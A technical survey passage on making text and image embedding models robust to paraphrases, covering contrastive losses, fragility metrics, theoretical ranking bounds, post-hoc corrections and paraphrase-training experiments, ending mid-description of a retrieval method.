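# Paraphrase-invariant training and post-hoc correction of embedding models

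## Embeddings, paraphrases and how fragility is measured

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text or an image into a vector, a list of usually several hundred numbers, so that inputs with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The vector is the input's embedding, and the network that computes it is an encoder. Search engines, duplicate detectors and content filters compare embeddings where older software compared words, which lets a search for "car" find a page that only mentions automobiles. But embeddings also depend on wording. Cheng, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Dual-encoder Vision-language Models for Paraphrased Retrieval*, searched a photo collection with CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that embed images and texts in one shared space. When they changed "kid" to "child" in the query "A young kid is holding a box of pizza", all but one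 of the top images changed.

To run such a search, the system embeds every image beforehand, embeds the query when it arrives, and scores each image by cosine similarity:

$$\operatorname{sim}(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The system sorts the images by this score and shows the highest-scoring ones.

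The results a user gets depend only on the order of the scores, and in a large collection many scores are nearly equal. For example, if image A is 70 degrees to one side of the query vector and image B is 71 degrees to the other, A ranks first, with a cosine similarity of 0.342 against 0.326 for B. Turning the query one degree towards B swaps the two scores and puts B first, although the old and new query vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9998.

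### How a contrastive loss trains an encoder

Training adjusts the encoder's weights on pairs of items that belong together, such as a photo and its caption or a question and its answer. The usual loss for this is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) named in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* and which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still describes as widely used. In the form that Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) use in *SimCSE*, a method for training sentence encoders, the loss for pair number $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs is

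$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\exp(s_{i1}/\tau)+\exp(s_{i2}/\tau)+\dots+\exp(s_{iN}/\tau)}$$

$s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embedding of item $i$ and the embedding of partner $j$, so $s_{ii}$ compares the item with its own true partner, the positive. The sum in the denominator runs over the partners of all $N$ items in the batch, so the other $N-1$ partners act as wrong answers, or negatives. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of $N$ candidates, and its negative logarithm is the loss, so a high probability gives a low loss. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If the true partner has similarity 0.8 and two negatives have 0.6 and 0.2, the right partner gets a probability of 0.42 and the loss is 0.86 at $\tau=1$, while at $\tau=0.1$ the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A low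 temperature concentrates the training on the negatives most similar to the item.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used this loss to train CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each batch contained 32,768 real pairs, which gave over a billion wrong pairings. The loss trained the model to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Training also adjusted the temperature, which started at 0.07.

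This procedure never compares one caption with another, so a sentence with "kid" and the same sentence with "child" end up close together only if the images paired with them happen to produce that result. Cheng and colleagues conjecture that the text data is also part of the cause. Web captions are noisy and often aren't full sentences, CLIP's text encoder started from random weights, and its 400 million captions are much less text than a large language model is trained on.

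### Paraphrase invariance and selectivity

A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the meaning relevant to the task. An encoder has paraphrase invariance if a text and its paraphrases get nearly the same embedding, or at least the same results. A good example comes from Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words:

- "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" should land close together.

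An encoder also needs selectivity, the ability to separate texts that differ in meaning even when their wording is almost identical:

- "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" should land apart.

Comparing word counts ranks the two pairs in the wrong order. If each sentence is represented as a vector of word counts, the sentences about flights in opposite directions have a cosine similarity of exactly 1, while the true paraphrases score about 0.73.

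An encoder can easily satisfy either demand alone. If it gave every text the same vector, it would be perfectly invariant but useless. An encoder that assigned a random vector to each distinct string would separate the two flights, but it would also separate "kid" from "child". A test that contains only paraphrases therefore can't distinguish a better encoder from one that gives all texts similar vectors.

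Ordinary training data does little for selectivity. Zhang and colleagues found that only about 1,000 of the 400,000 real question pairs in the Quora Question Pairs collection used exactly the same words, and just 20% of those differed in meaning. They trained BERT, a language model, on this collection to judge whether two questions match. It got over 90% right on questions of the same kind but 33% on word-swapped ones. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised the second score to 85% without lowering the first. BERT read both sentences together, which is easier than embedding each one separately, so these scores don't apply directly to embedding models. Embedding models trained on ordinary data still face the same shortage of examples.

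The batch negatives in InfoNCE have the same weakness, since a random batch will rarely contain the reverse flight. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, training examples that look like a match but have a different meaning. Gao and colleagues took theirs from datasets in which annotators had read a sentence and written one sentence that must be true given the first and one that must be false. They used the true sentence as the positive and added the false one to the denominator of the loss as an extra negative.

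### Why "same meaning" depends on the task

That choice of positives determines which sentences the encoder will treat as the same, and "same" means something different in each source of pairs. A sentence that follows from another may leave out half its details. Gao and colleagues also tried pairs of captions that different people wrote for one photo, which can mention different things in it, as well as question pairs from Quora and machine-translated paraphrases.

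Human raters also disagree about which sentences are paraphrases. *PAWS* kept only pairs on which at least four of five raters agreed. One excluded pair consisted of a question about why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music and the same question with the centuries swapped. Three raters thought the swap changed the meaning and two did not. The two questions are interchangeable for someone looking for an article on the subject, but may not be for someone checking which century a critic was complaining about.

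*C-STS* (2023) models an overall similarity rating as a weighted average of similarities on separate aspects, with each rater choosing the weights privately. Take "A man plays guitar on stage" and "A woman plays guitar on stage", with similarity 1 on the action and 0 on the person. A rater who puts 80% of the weight on the action gives 0.8, and one who puts 80% on the person gives 0.2. *C-STS* therefore names the aspect before asking for the rating. This helps less than one might hope. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated the *C-STS* validation set and found discrepancies on 55% of the items, which they attributed to errors in the original labels, badly defined aspects and an unclear task definition.

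Every fragility score depends on what researchers count as a paraphrase. Cheng and colleagues used a strict rule, keeping only pairs that human annotators rated 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. This excluded a pair in which one text described a slice of pizza on a napkin and the other a piece of pizza on a paper towel. A looser rule would include pairs that differ slightly in meaning, and some of the apparent fragility would then be the encoder responding correctly to those differences.

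### The measures

The simplest measure is the cosine shift, which is one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a text and its rewording. It needs no search collection or labels. But as the one-degree example shows, a tiny shift can reorder results, and a large one can leave the order unchanged if no competitor is near. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) divide the change in ranking by the cosine shift, correct for how far apart queries lie in general, and take the logarithm to get a brittleness index. Paraphrases changed the rankings a lot, but they also moved the vectors a long way. Trivial edits, such as adding a full stop, had the highest brittleness because they disturbed the ranking while hardly moving the vector.

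Rank overlap measures the results directly. Let $x_d$ be the number of results that a query and its paraphrase have in common among their top $d$. Cheng and colleagues use average overlap and Jaccard similarity:

$$\text{AO@}k=\frac{1}{k}\left(\frac{x_1}{1}+\frac{x_2}{2}+\dots+\frac{x_k}{k}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{JS@}k=\frac{x_k}{2k-x_k}$$

The $2k-x_k$ at the bottom of JS@k is the number of different results in the two lists together.

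Suppose the query returns images A, B, C, D in that order and the paraphrase returns E, A, B, C.

| Depth $d$ | Query | Paraphrase | Shared images | Shared ÷ $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | E | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | A, B | E, A | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | A, B, C | E, A, B | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | E, A, B, C | 3 | 0.75 |

AO@4 is the average of the last column, 0.48. JS@4 uses only the bottom row, where the lists share three of five distinct images, so it is 0.60. If E moves to the end, so that the paraphrase returns A, B, C, E, JS@4 is still 0.60 but AO@4 rises to 0.94, because an image near the top of both lists is counted again at every greater depth. This makes AO a good fit for search, where people mostly look at the first few results.

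JS@k is usually lower than the fraction of images two lists share. Two top tens with five images in common score 0.33, and they need seven in common to pass 0.5. The pizza query was an unusually bad case. Over the full set of caption pairs that Cheng and colleagues collected, the same kind of CLIP model averaged a JS@10 of 0.58 when it searched 5,000 images, or roughly seven shared out of ten. With 128,000 images to search, the average fell to 0.43. The queries and the encoder were the same both times, so a rank overlap is hard to interpret without the size of the collection.

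Rank-biased overlap, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (2010), is a weighted average of the agreement between two lists at every depth. The weights shrink with depth, and a parameter $p$ sets how quickly. Published values are not always comparable because papers can use different formulas. The standard formula, as Corsi and Urbano give it in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024), divides the number of shared items by the depth, whereas Tran and Rossetto's printed formula divides it by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. If their code follows the printed formula, their rankings look less stable than they would under the standard measure.

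All of these overlap measures ignore whether the results are any good. An encoder that returned the same ten wrong images for both wordings would score a perfect 1. Accuracy has to come in separately, and the two numbers that matter are clean accuracy, the score on the original, unreworded test inputs, and the robustness gap, which is clean accuracy minus the score on the reworded inputs. It is tempting to judge a method by the gap alone. Some invented numbers show why that goes wrong:

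| | Clean accuracy | Score on reworded inputs | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| After method A | 88 | 74 | 14 |
| After method B | 71 | 68 | 3 |

Method A gets four more reworded queries in a hundred right, but its gap is four points wider because accuracy on the original wordings improved even more. Method B has the smallest gap of the three models and the lowest accuracy on both wordings. A is therefore the best choice for handling reworded queries, although B would look best in a table that reported only the gap.

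The last common measure, semantic textual similarity (STS), compares the encoder's similarity scores with human ratings. Raters score sentence pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning), and the encoder's result is the correlation between its cosine similarities and their ratings. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the scale and introduces the STS Benchmark (STS-B), which many later papers use. A pair scores 5 if, for example, a bird "is bathing in the sink" in one sentence and a birdie "is washing itself in the water basin" in the other. A pair scores 4 if some unimportant details differ. Some papers report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, and others report Spearman correlation, which compares only their order.

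STS tests both demands a little, since it rewards high scores for paraphrases and low ones for unrelated sentences, but it is a weak test of selectivity. Misjudging a few reversed flights barely changes a correlation over hundreds of mixed pairs, and word matching alone can score fairly well. Cer and colleagues report that a baseline that only checked which words appear in each sentence would have placed 23rd among the 44 systems that entered every track.

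A good STS score also doesn't guarantee high clean accuracy. Cheng and colleagues trained a small CLIP-style model and a variant whose text encoder was a pretrained language model with frozen weights. The variant had a higher AO@10 (65.6%, up from 50.9%) and a higher Pearson correlation on STS-B (82.1, up from 71.8), but its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photos into 1,000 classes, was only 18.7%, compared with 29.0% for the first model.

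### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show what a loss or a correction can achieve under stated assumptions, which real encoders may not meet. A controlled experiment changes one thing about an encoder and holds the rest fixed, so researchers can attribute the result to that change, at least for that data and model size. Comparisons of released models show how fragile the available encoders are, but the models differ in data, size and training, so the reasons remain uncertain. *PTEB* (2025) makes such a comparison, using a language model to paraphrase the test data afresh at each evaluation. Frank and Afli's *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tests 16 models on changes in style, length and language. Audits of software in use can find failures that affect people, but usually in one system at a time.

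## What training losses and corrections can achieve in theory

A search result changes when a new wording moves the query's vector far enough, and in the right direction, for one document to overtake another. If a document's lead is large enough, no paraphrase at a given distance from the original query can overturn it, and a short derivation gives this threshold.

### When a ranking survives rewording

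Let $\mathbf q$ be the embedding of a query, $\mathbf q'$ the embedding of its paraphrase, and $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ the embeddings of two documents. All four have length 1, so cosine similarity is just the dot product. If document $\mathbf a$ ranks above $\mathbf b$, its lead is $\mathbf q\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)$. After the rewording the lead is

$$\mathbf q'\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)=\mathbf q\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)+(\mathbf q'-\mathbf q)\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)$$

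By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last term can therefore reduce the lead by at most $\|\mathbf q'-\mathbf q\|\,\|\mathbf a-\mathbf b\|$, and the order survives whenever

$$\mathbf q\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)>\|\mathbf q'-\mathbf q\|\,\|\mathbf a-\mathbf b\|$$

Two unit vectors with cosine similarity $c$ lie $\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart. Suppose the query and its paraphrase have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the two documents 0.8. The query then moves by $\sqrt{0.1}=0.316$ and the documents are $\sqrt{0.4}=0.632$ apart, so the difference between their scores can change by at most the product, 0.2. A document that scores 0.75 stays ahead of one that scores 0.50, whichever way the paraphrase moves the query. If the scores are 0.75 and 0.60, some shifts of the same length would swap them. The inequality is slightly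 loose because it doesn't require the paraphrase's vector to have length 1. Adding that requirement lowers the safe lead from 0.2 to 0.197.

The same calculation gives the safe lead for other similarities:

| Query–paraphrase cosine | Documents at cosine 0.5 | Documents at cosine 0.8 | Documents at cosine 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.316 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.089 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.014 |

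The safe lead shrinks only with the square root of the cosine shift. If training raised the similarity of paraphrases from 0.95 to 0.99, the cosine shift would fall to a fifth of its previous value, but the safe lead for documents at a similarity of 0.8 would fall from 0.200 to 0.089.

Most shifts change the lead much less than the worst one does. In a space of 768 dimensions, a common size, a shift of length 0.316 in a random direction would typically change the lead in the example by about 0.007, because almost all of the movement is perpendicular to the line between the documents. But there is no reason to expect rewording to move vectors in random directions, so finding out how close real changes come to the worst case of 0.2 requires measurement.

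*PAGR* (2026), which sets out a framework for retrieval, proves a coarser rule for a whole result list. If rewording changes every score by at most $\varepsilon$, the top $k$ results keep the same members whenever the scores at ranks $k$ and $k+1$ differ by more than $2\varepsilon$. A shift of length 0.316 can change a score by as much as 0.316, so this rule requires a gap of more than 0.632. The pairwise bound allows a smaller gap because the scores of similar documents rise and fall together, but checking it means comparing every document above the cut with every document below it. *PAGR* recommends reporting the gap at the cut as a measure of robustness. It also notes that an encoder can be perfectly stable and still be systematically biased.

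Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, prove a similar result for systems that return every document scoring above a fixed threshold $\tau$. If relevant documents score at least $\tau+m$ and all others at most $\tau-m$, shifting the query embedding by less than the margin $m$ leaves the results correct. They also work out how large $m$ can be when every possible group of $k$ documents must have a query that retrieves exactly that group. With $\tau=0$ and a collection much larger than $k$, the largest possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt k)$, however many dimensions the embeddings have. For groups of 100 documents that is 0.05, so the guarantee covers only paraphrases whose cosine similarity to the original query is about 0.999 or more. Real collections don't need a query for every group of documents and may have larger margins.

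Bangachev and colleagues extend the guarantee from vectors to inputs by assuming that small changes to an input cause only small changes to its vector. This is hard to apply to text, where adding "not" is a smaller edit than most paraphrases. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) avoids the problem by using two explicit lists of edits to a text, the first containing rewordings and the second containing changes of meaning, such as negations and swapped roles. The selective gap is the smallest squared shift in the text's vector on the second list minus the largest on the first. If the worst paraphrase has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original and the reversed flight has 0.97, the squared shifts are 0.10 and 0.06 and the gap is −0.04, so the encoder fails for that text. A positive gap proves selectivity only for the listed edits.

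### Alignment, uniformity and collapse

The most direct way to shorten the shift is to include it in the training loss. One such consistency loss is the average squared distance between the embeddings of a text and its paraphrase, which equals $2-2c$ for unit vectors with average cosine similarity $c$. An encoder that gives every text the same vector brings this loss to zero, an outcome researchers call collapse.

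Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, separate the two things a useful encoder needs. Alignment means that positive pairs lie close together, and uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors. A common form of the two losses is

$$L_{\text{align}}=\operatorname{mean}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2\qquad\qquad L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\operatorname{mean}\,\exp\!\left(-2\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2\right)$$

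Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair, and $x$ and $y$ are two inputs drawn at random. A collapsed encoder has an alignment loss of 0, which is the best possible value, and a uniformity loss of 0, which is the worst possible value. If the embeddings of all unrelated texts were at right angles, their squared distances would be 2 and the uniformity loss would be −4.

InfoNCE rewards both alignment and uniformity. Wang and Isola proved that, as the number of negatives grows without limit, the loss splits into one term for each. Collapse therefore produces a high loss. If all similarities are equal, each of the $N$ candidates gets probability $1/N$ and the loss is $\log N$, or 10.4 for CLIP's batches of 32,768. The two goals still conflict on a finite dataset, because perfect alignment gives a text and all its paraphrases one vector, and a finite number of points can't cover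 a sphere evenly. When Wang and Isola weighted alignment far above uniformity, all inputs collapsed to one vector. On sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, training with only the alignment and uniformity losses worked less well than training with the contrastive loss.

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of methods that use only positive pairs and prevent collapse without negatives. BYOL trains the encoder to match a slowly updated copy of itself. Barlow Twins requires each coordinate to agree between the two members of a pair and penalises correlations between different coordinates, which prevents the encoder from giving every input the same vector.

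Partial collapse is harder to notice. For example, if we add the same unit vector, perpendicular to all the embeddings, to each embedding and rescale the results to length 1, every cosine similarity $c$ becomes $(1+c)/2$. The similarity between two paraphrases might rise from 0.95 to 0.975, which halves the consistency loss, while the similarity between two unrelated texts rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The lower loss doesn't improve search results, because a higher old score always gives a higher new score and the rankings stay the same.

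A contrastive loss has the opposite weakness, in that its pull can fade while paraphrases are still some distance apart. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of the loss for image-text models into a pull towards the true partner and pushes away from the other items. Once every true partner is clearly the closest, both the loss and its gradient are near zero, even if the partners remain far apart. In simulations with a few points, training stopped at such a solution although a perfectly aligned one had a slightly lower loss. We therefore can't infer where training will end from a theorem about the minimum of a loss. Adding a consistency loss to InfoNCE should keep pulling paraphrases together after the contrastive pull has faded, but we can't work out from the algebra how strong it should be.

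A further difficulty arises when a batch contains several paraphrases of one text and InfoNCE treats each as a correct partner but keeps the others in its denominator. Two correct partners can't both have a probability of 1, so the lowest combined loss is 1.39, reached when each has a probability of one half. Bangachev and colleagues prove that if the two have unequal similarities to the text, the loss grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, even when both rank above every incorrect partner. A sigmoid loss avoids this by classifying each pair separately as a match or non-match. In their simulations, it produced larger margins than InfoNCE and separated the items in far fewer dimensions. The simulations adjusted the vectors directly, without an encoder or any text, so the advantage is expected but not yet demonstrated for paraphrase training.

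### How training pairs can erase meaning

von Kügelgen and colleagues prove what training on positive pairs preserves. In their model, hidden variables generate each input. The variables that are always the same in both members of a pair are called content, and those that may differ are called style. Under their assumptions, which include continuous variables and a smooth, invertible process that turns them into inputs, training recovers the content and discards the style. Text is made of discrete words, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, although they expect the result to hold more widely.

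In this model, the training pairs alone determine what counts as content. If some supposed paraphrases add or drop a "not", negation counts as style. A consistency loss carries the same risk even without the theorem's assumptions, because an encoder can reach zero loss only by giving both members of every pair the same vector. If the data pairs "The drug is safe" with "The drug is not safe", those two sentences must therefore share a vector. Slight differences can also add up across pairs. If text A is paired with B and B with C, zero loss requires A and C to have the same vector, even if nobody would call them paraphrases.

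InfoNCE responds to errors more gradually. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that, at its optimum, $\exp(s/\tau)$ is proportional to how much more often two items occur as a pair than they would by chance. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the paraphrase pairs flip a negation and that the two versions of each statement are equally common in the data. The ideal similarity scores then satisfy

$$s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{negated}}=\tau\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

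With the temperature at 0.07, the starting value in CLIP's training, an error rate of 1% gives a difference of 0.32, 5% gives 0.21, 20% gives 0.10 and 50% gives zero. A few bad pairs therefore reduce the difference but don't eliminate it. This result assumes unlimited data and an encoder that can produce any pattern of similarities, so real training may do worse.

*How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of error in image classification. Random crops of a dog photo may show only a blanket or some fog, yet training treats them as two views of a dog. Chen and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the gap between the later classification loss and the contrastive loss. False pairs add a term that raises the upper bound and lowers the lower bound. A low contrastive loss therefore becomes a weaker guarantee of good classification,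 but the bounds alone don't prove that accuracy must fall.

Chen and colleagues recommend milder image alterations, which produce fewer false pairs. Milder alterations also create less overlap between different images of the same class, and training needs that overlap to connect them. By analogy, milder paraphrases should preserve meaning better but teach the encoder fewer new wordings.

Even perfect paraphrase pairs do little to separate near-identical texts, so training also needs hard negatives. The loss pushes an item $i$ away from a negative $j$ with strength $p_{ij}/\tau$, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability it assigns to $j$ being the partner of $i$. It pulls $i$ towards its true partner with strength $(1-p_{ii})/\tau$, which equals the sum of the pushes.

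In the earlier example, with a true partner at 0.8, negatives at 0.6 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, the loss was 0.13. Adding the reverse flight at 0.78 raises it to 0.67, and 86% of the total push now acts on that text. Labelling errors can therefore do more harm, because if the supposed hard negative is really a paraphrase, most of the push separates two texts that belong together. The question about 20th- and 21st-century music, on which the raters in *PAWS* disagreed, could be such a case for some searches.

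The formula shows only the effect on the negatives in the batch. Training on reversed flights might also make an encoder sensitive to "not", or to a changed dose in a medical text, but the loss does not guarantee this.

### What corrections can do to finished embeddings

Some corrections can be ruled out without an experiment. An orthogonal map is a rotation or reflection, represented by a matrix $Q$ with $Q^{\mathsf T}Q=I$. Applying it to two embeddings gives

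$$(Q\mathbf u)\cdot(Q\mathbf v)=\mathbf u^{\mathsf T}Q^{\mathsf T}Q\,\mathbf v=\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf v$$

Rotating all the final embeddings together preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so every cosine similarity and every ranking stays the same. No such rotation can make search less fragile. In an image-text model, rotating only the text embeddings changes their scores against the images. But a query and its paraphrase keep their cosine similarity of 0.95, and the shift between their embeddings is as long as before. The proof covers only the final vectors, because a rotation inside the network can change what the later layers compute.

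CLIP-style models place images and texts in separate regions, and the distance between the regions is called the modality gap. Chowers and colleagues prove that moving every text by the same vector, perpendicular to the differences among the texts, leaves each image's nearest text unchanged, because the squared distance from the image to every text changes by the same amount. They also prove that closing the gap in this way makes the nearest text less likely to change when noise moves the text vectors. Noise $\mathbf e$ changes the squared distance between an image $\mathbf y$ and a text $\mathbf x$ by $-2(\mathbf y-\mathbf x)\cdot\mathbf e+\|\mathbf e\|^2$, and the first term grows with the distance between them. The robustness proof assumes that the noise averages to zero and is equally strong in every direction, but their own measurements of rephrased text contradict these assumptions.

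Projection tries to delete the movement that rewording causes. If $\mathbf r$ is a unit vector along which paraphrases tend to differ, the corrected embedding is

$$\mathbf x-(\mathbf r\cdot\mathbf x)\,\mathbf r$$

The projection removes all movement along $\mathbf r$, whatever caused it. Suppose a rewording moves a text by 0.30 along $\mathbf r$ and 0.10 perpendicular to it. If a negation moves the same text by 0.24 and 0.18, the projection leaves shifts of 0.10 for the rewording and 0.18 for the negation, so the negation stands out more than before. If the negation instead moves the text by 0.30 and 0.05, the remaining shifts are 0.10 and 0.05, and the corrected encoder responds more to the harmless rewording than to the negation. Projection increases the shift from a change in meaning relative to the shift from a rewording only if $\mathbf r$ accounts for a larger share of the rewording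 shift. These figures omit the final rescaling to length 1, which affects both shifts in nearly the same way.

In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) measured how much the movement caused by rewording overlaps with the movement caused by changes of meaning inside seven language models. They used 1,400 original sentences, each with about 24 rewordings and 21 changes of meaning, including negations. For each set of directions, they divided the squared movement from changes of meaning by the squared movement from rewording. Along random directions the ratio was between 0.57 and 0.86, so rewording moved the vectors more than changes of meaning did. The ratio was only slightly higher along the directions of greatest variation in the data, at 0.58 to 0.93. Directions trained to respond to meaning and ignore rewording reached 1.05 to 2.05, or 0.96 to 1.76 on sentences unrelated to those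 used in training.

A projection that removes most of the effect of rewording would therefore probably also remove some meaning. But these vectors were internal states of text-generating models that had not been trained to place paraphrases close together, and the rewordings included turning statements into questions and commands. Embedding models may better separate shifts caused by rewording from shifts caused by changes in meaning.

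Averaging uses several wordings of the same query. Let the embedding of paraphrase number $i$ be $\mathbf q+\mathbf s+\mathbf e_i$, where $\mathbf q$ is the original query's embedding, $\mathbf s$ is a shift that all the paraphrases share, and $\mathbf e_i$ is an independent error with mean zero and expected squared length $\sigma^2$. The average of $n$ such embeddings has an expected squared distance from $\mathbf q$ of

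$$\|\mathbf s\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging over paraphrases partly cancels the independent errors but leaves the shared shift. For example, suppose the total is 0.10 (a cosine similarity of 0.95), with 0.02 from the shared shift and 0.08 from independent errors. Averaging four paraphrases reduces the total to 0.04 and averaging sixteen reduces it to 0.025, but no number of paraphrases can bring it below 0.02. For two documents with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the safe lead calculated from these typical distances falls from 0.2 to 0.1 with sixteen paraphrases, and would fall only to 0.09 with an unlimited number.

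A shared shift is likely if one language model writes all the paraphrases, since it may make every query more formal or replace the same slang each time. The shift $\mathbf s$ changes the lead of document $\mathbf a$ over $\mathbf b$ by $\mathbf s\cdot(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)$, however many paraphrases are averaged. If two people word the same query differently and the system averages paraphrases for each, both queries may shift in the same way. Both people could then get identical results with the wrong document ranked first.

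## Experiments that train text embeddings on paraphrases

Researchers were training sentence embeddings on paraphrases three years before van den Oord and colleagues published InfoNCE. Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, took about three million phrase pairs from the Paraphrase Database, an automatically compiled collection of English phrases with similar meanings. For each pair $x_1$ and $x_2$, they picked a negative phrase $t$ from the same batch and minimised

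$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-\cos(x_1,x_2)+\cos(x_1,t)\bigr)$$

Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two phrases' embeddings, and a second term does the same for $x_2$ with its own negative. Each term falls to zero once the paraphrase is more similar than the negative by the margin $\delta$. With a margin of 0.4, a paraphrase at 0.8 and a negative at 0.6 give a loss of 0.2, and the term has no further effect once the negative drops to 0.4. One of the two sampling schemes they tried always chose the most similar phrase in the batch, apart from the true partner, as the negative. They note that this phrase is occasionally a real paraphrase.

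Wieting and colleagues compared six architectures. The simplest averages the vectors of the words in a text, while the most complex, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads the words in order. The LSTM did best on phrase pairs like those in the training data, but on 22 STS datasets, averaging beat the best LSTM by 16.5 points of Pearson correlation. Averaging the trained word vectors also scored 12.8 points higher than averaging the initial ones, so training on the phrase pairs clearly helped.

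But an average ignores word order, just as the word counts in the flights example do. So the best model on those 22 datasets could not tell the two flights apart, no matter how long it trained.

*ParaNMT-50M* (2017) moved from phrases to whole sentences and used machine translation to produce more than 50 million paraphrase pairs. It translated the foreign half of a bilingual corpus into English and paired each translation with the corpus's existing English sentence. Embeddings trained on these pairs outscored the supervised entries in the SemEval similarity competitions.

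Gao and colleagues then applied InfoNCE to sentence embeddings in SimCSE. Its unsupervised version needs no paraphrases because the encoder processes each sentence twice with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and the two slightly different embeddings form the positive pair. The supervised version trains on the annotators' true and false sentences described earlier. With a BERT encoder, the two versions reached average Spearman correlations of 76.3 and 81.6 on seven STS datasets.

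Gao and colleagues also tested which positives work best, using 134,000 pairs from each source. On the STS-B development set, the annotators' true sentences gave a score of 84.1, the Quora question pairs 81.8 and the machine-translated *ParaNMT-50M* pairs 79.7. The unsupervised version, trained on a million Wikipedia sentences without paraphrases, scored 82.5, which is higher than the *ParaNMT-50M* result. One likely reason is that a translated sentence tends to repeat much of the original's wording, which leaves the encoder little to learn. Adding the false sentences as hard negatives to the full set of true ones raised the score from 84.9 to 86.2.

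These are all similarity scores, and a model that scores well on similarity can still do poorly at search. *One Embedder, Any Task* (Su, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared SimCSE with Contriever, an encoder of the same size built for search. SimCSE scored higher on STS (79.1 against 76.5) but lower on retrieval (21.9 against 41.9).

### Pairs with the same words and different meanings

*PAWS* targets the weakness of the averaging model. Zhang and colleagues made its pairs by swapping words within a sentence and by translating sentences into another language and back. Training on these pairs helped BERT greatly, but models that couldn't relate distant words to one another still failed after it, so hard examples help only if the architecture can represent the difference they contain.

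Current encoders can represent word order, but an embedding model may still gain less from the same pairs than BERT did, because it has to encode the direction of the flight in a single vector without access to the sentence it will be compared with.

### Training search encoders on altered queries

Search adds a practical constraint, because any method that changes the document encoder forces the operator to embed the whole collection again.

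The most direct method is data augmentation. Developers add altered copies of the training queries and keep the original relevant passages as the correct answers. The training objective doesn't compare a query with its altered copy, so their embeddings end up close together only if matching both to the same passage has that effect.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robust Dense Retrieval via Local Ranking Alignment*, compare the two queries through their rankings. Their method, RoDR, trains the encoder so that an altered query ranks the passages in the batch in the same way as the original query. A standard way to write such a loss is to turn each query's scores into probabilities, as InfoNCE does, and to penalise the difference:

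$$\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{p'_j}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of passage $j$ under the original query and $p'_j$ is its probability under the altered query. Suppose three passages score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 under the original query and the temperature is 0.1. If the altered query lowers only the first score, to 0.7, the loss is 0.07. If it lowers all three scores by 0.1, the loss is zero because the differences between the scores stay the same. A consistency loss on the vectors would penalise both changes, even though the second doesn't affect the ranking.

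Chen, Luo and colleagues used eight kinds of query alteration and tested on two collections, MS MARCO (real web searches) and ANTIQUE. They report significant improvements on both the altered and the original queries. Because the original queries contain no rewording, some of the benefit may come from additional training or a generally better loss rather than from robustness to rewording.

Campos, Zhai and Magnani (2023), in *Noise-Robust Dense Retrieval via Contrastive Alignment Post Training*, leave the document encoder and the stored vectors alone. Their method, CAPOT, takes a finished search model and continues training only the query encoder. The two main parts of its loss are

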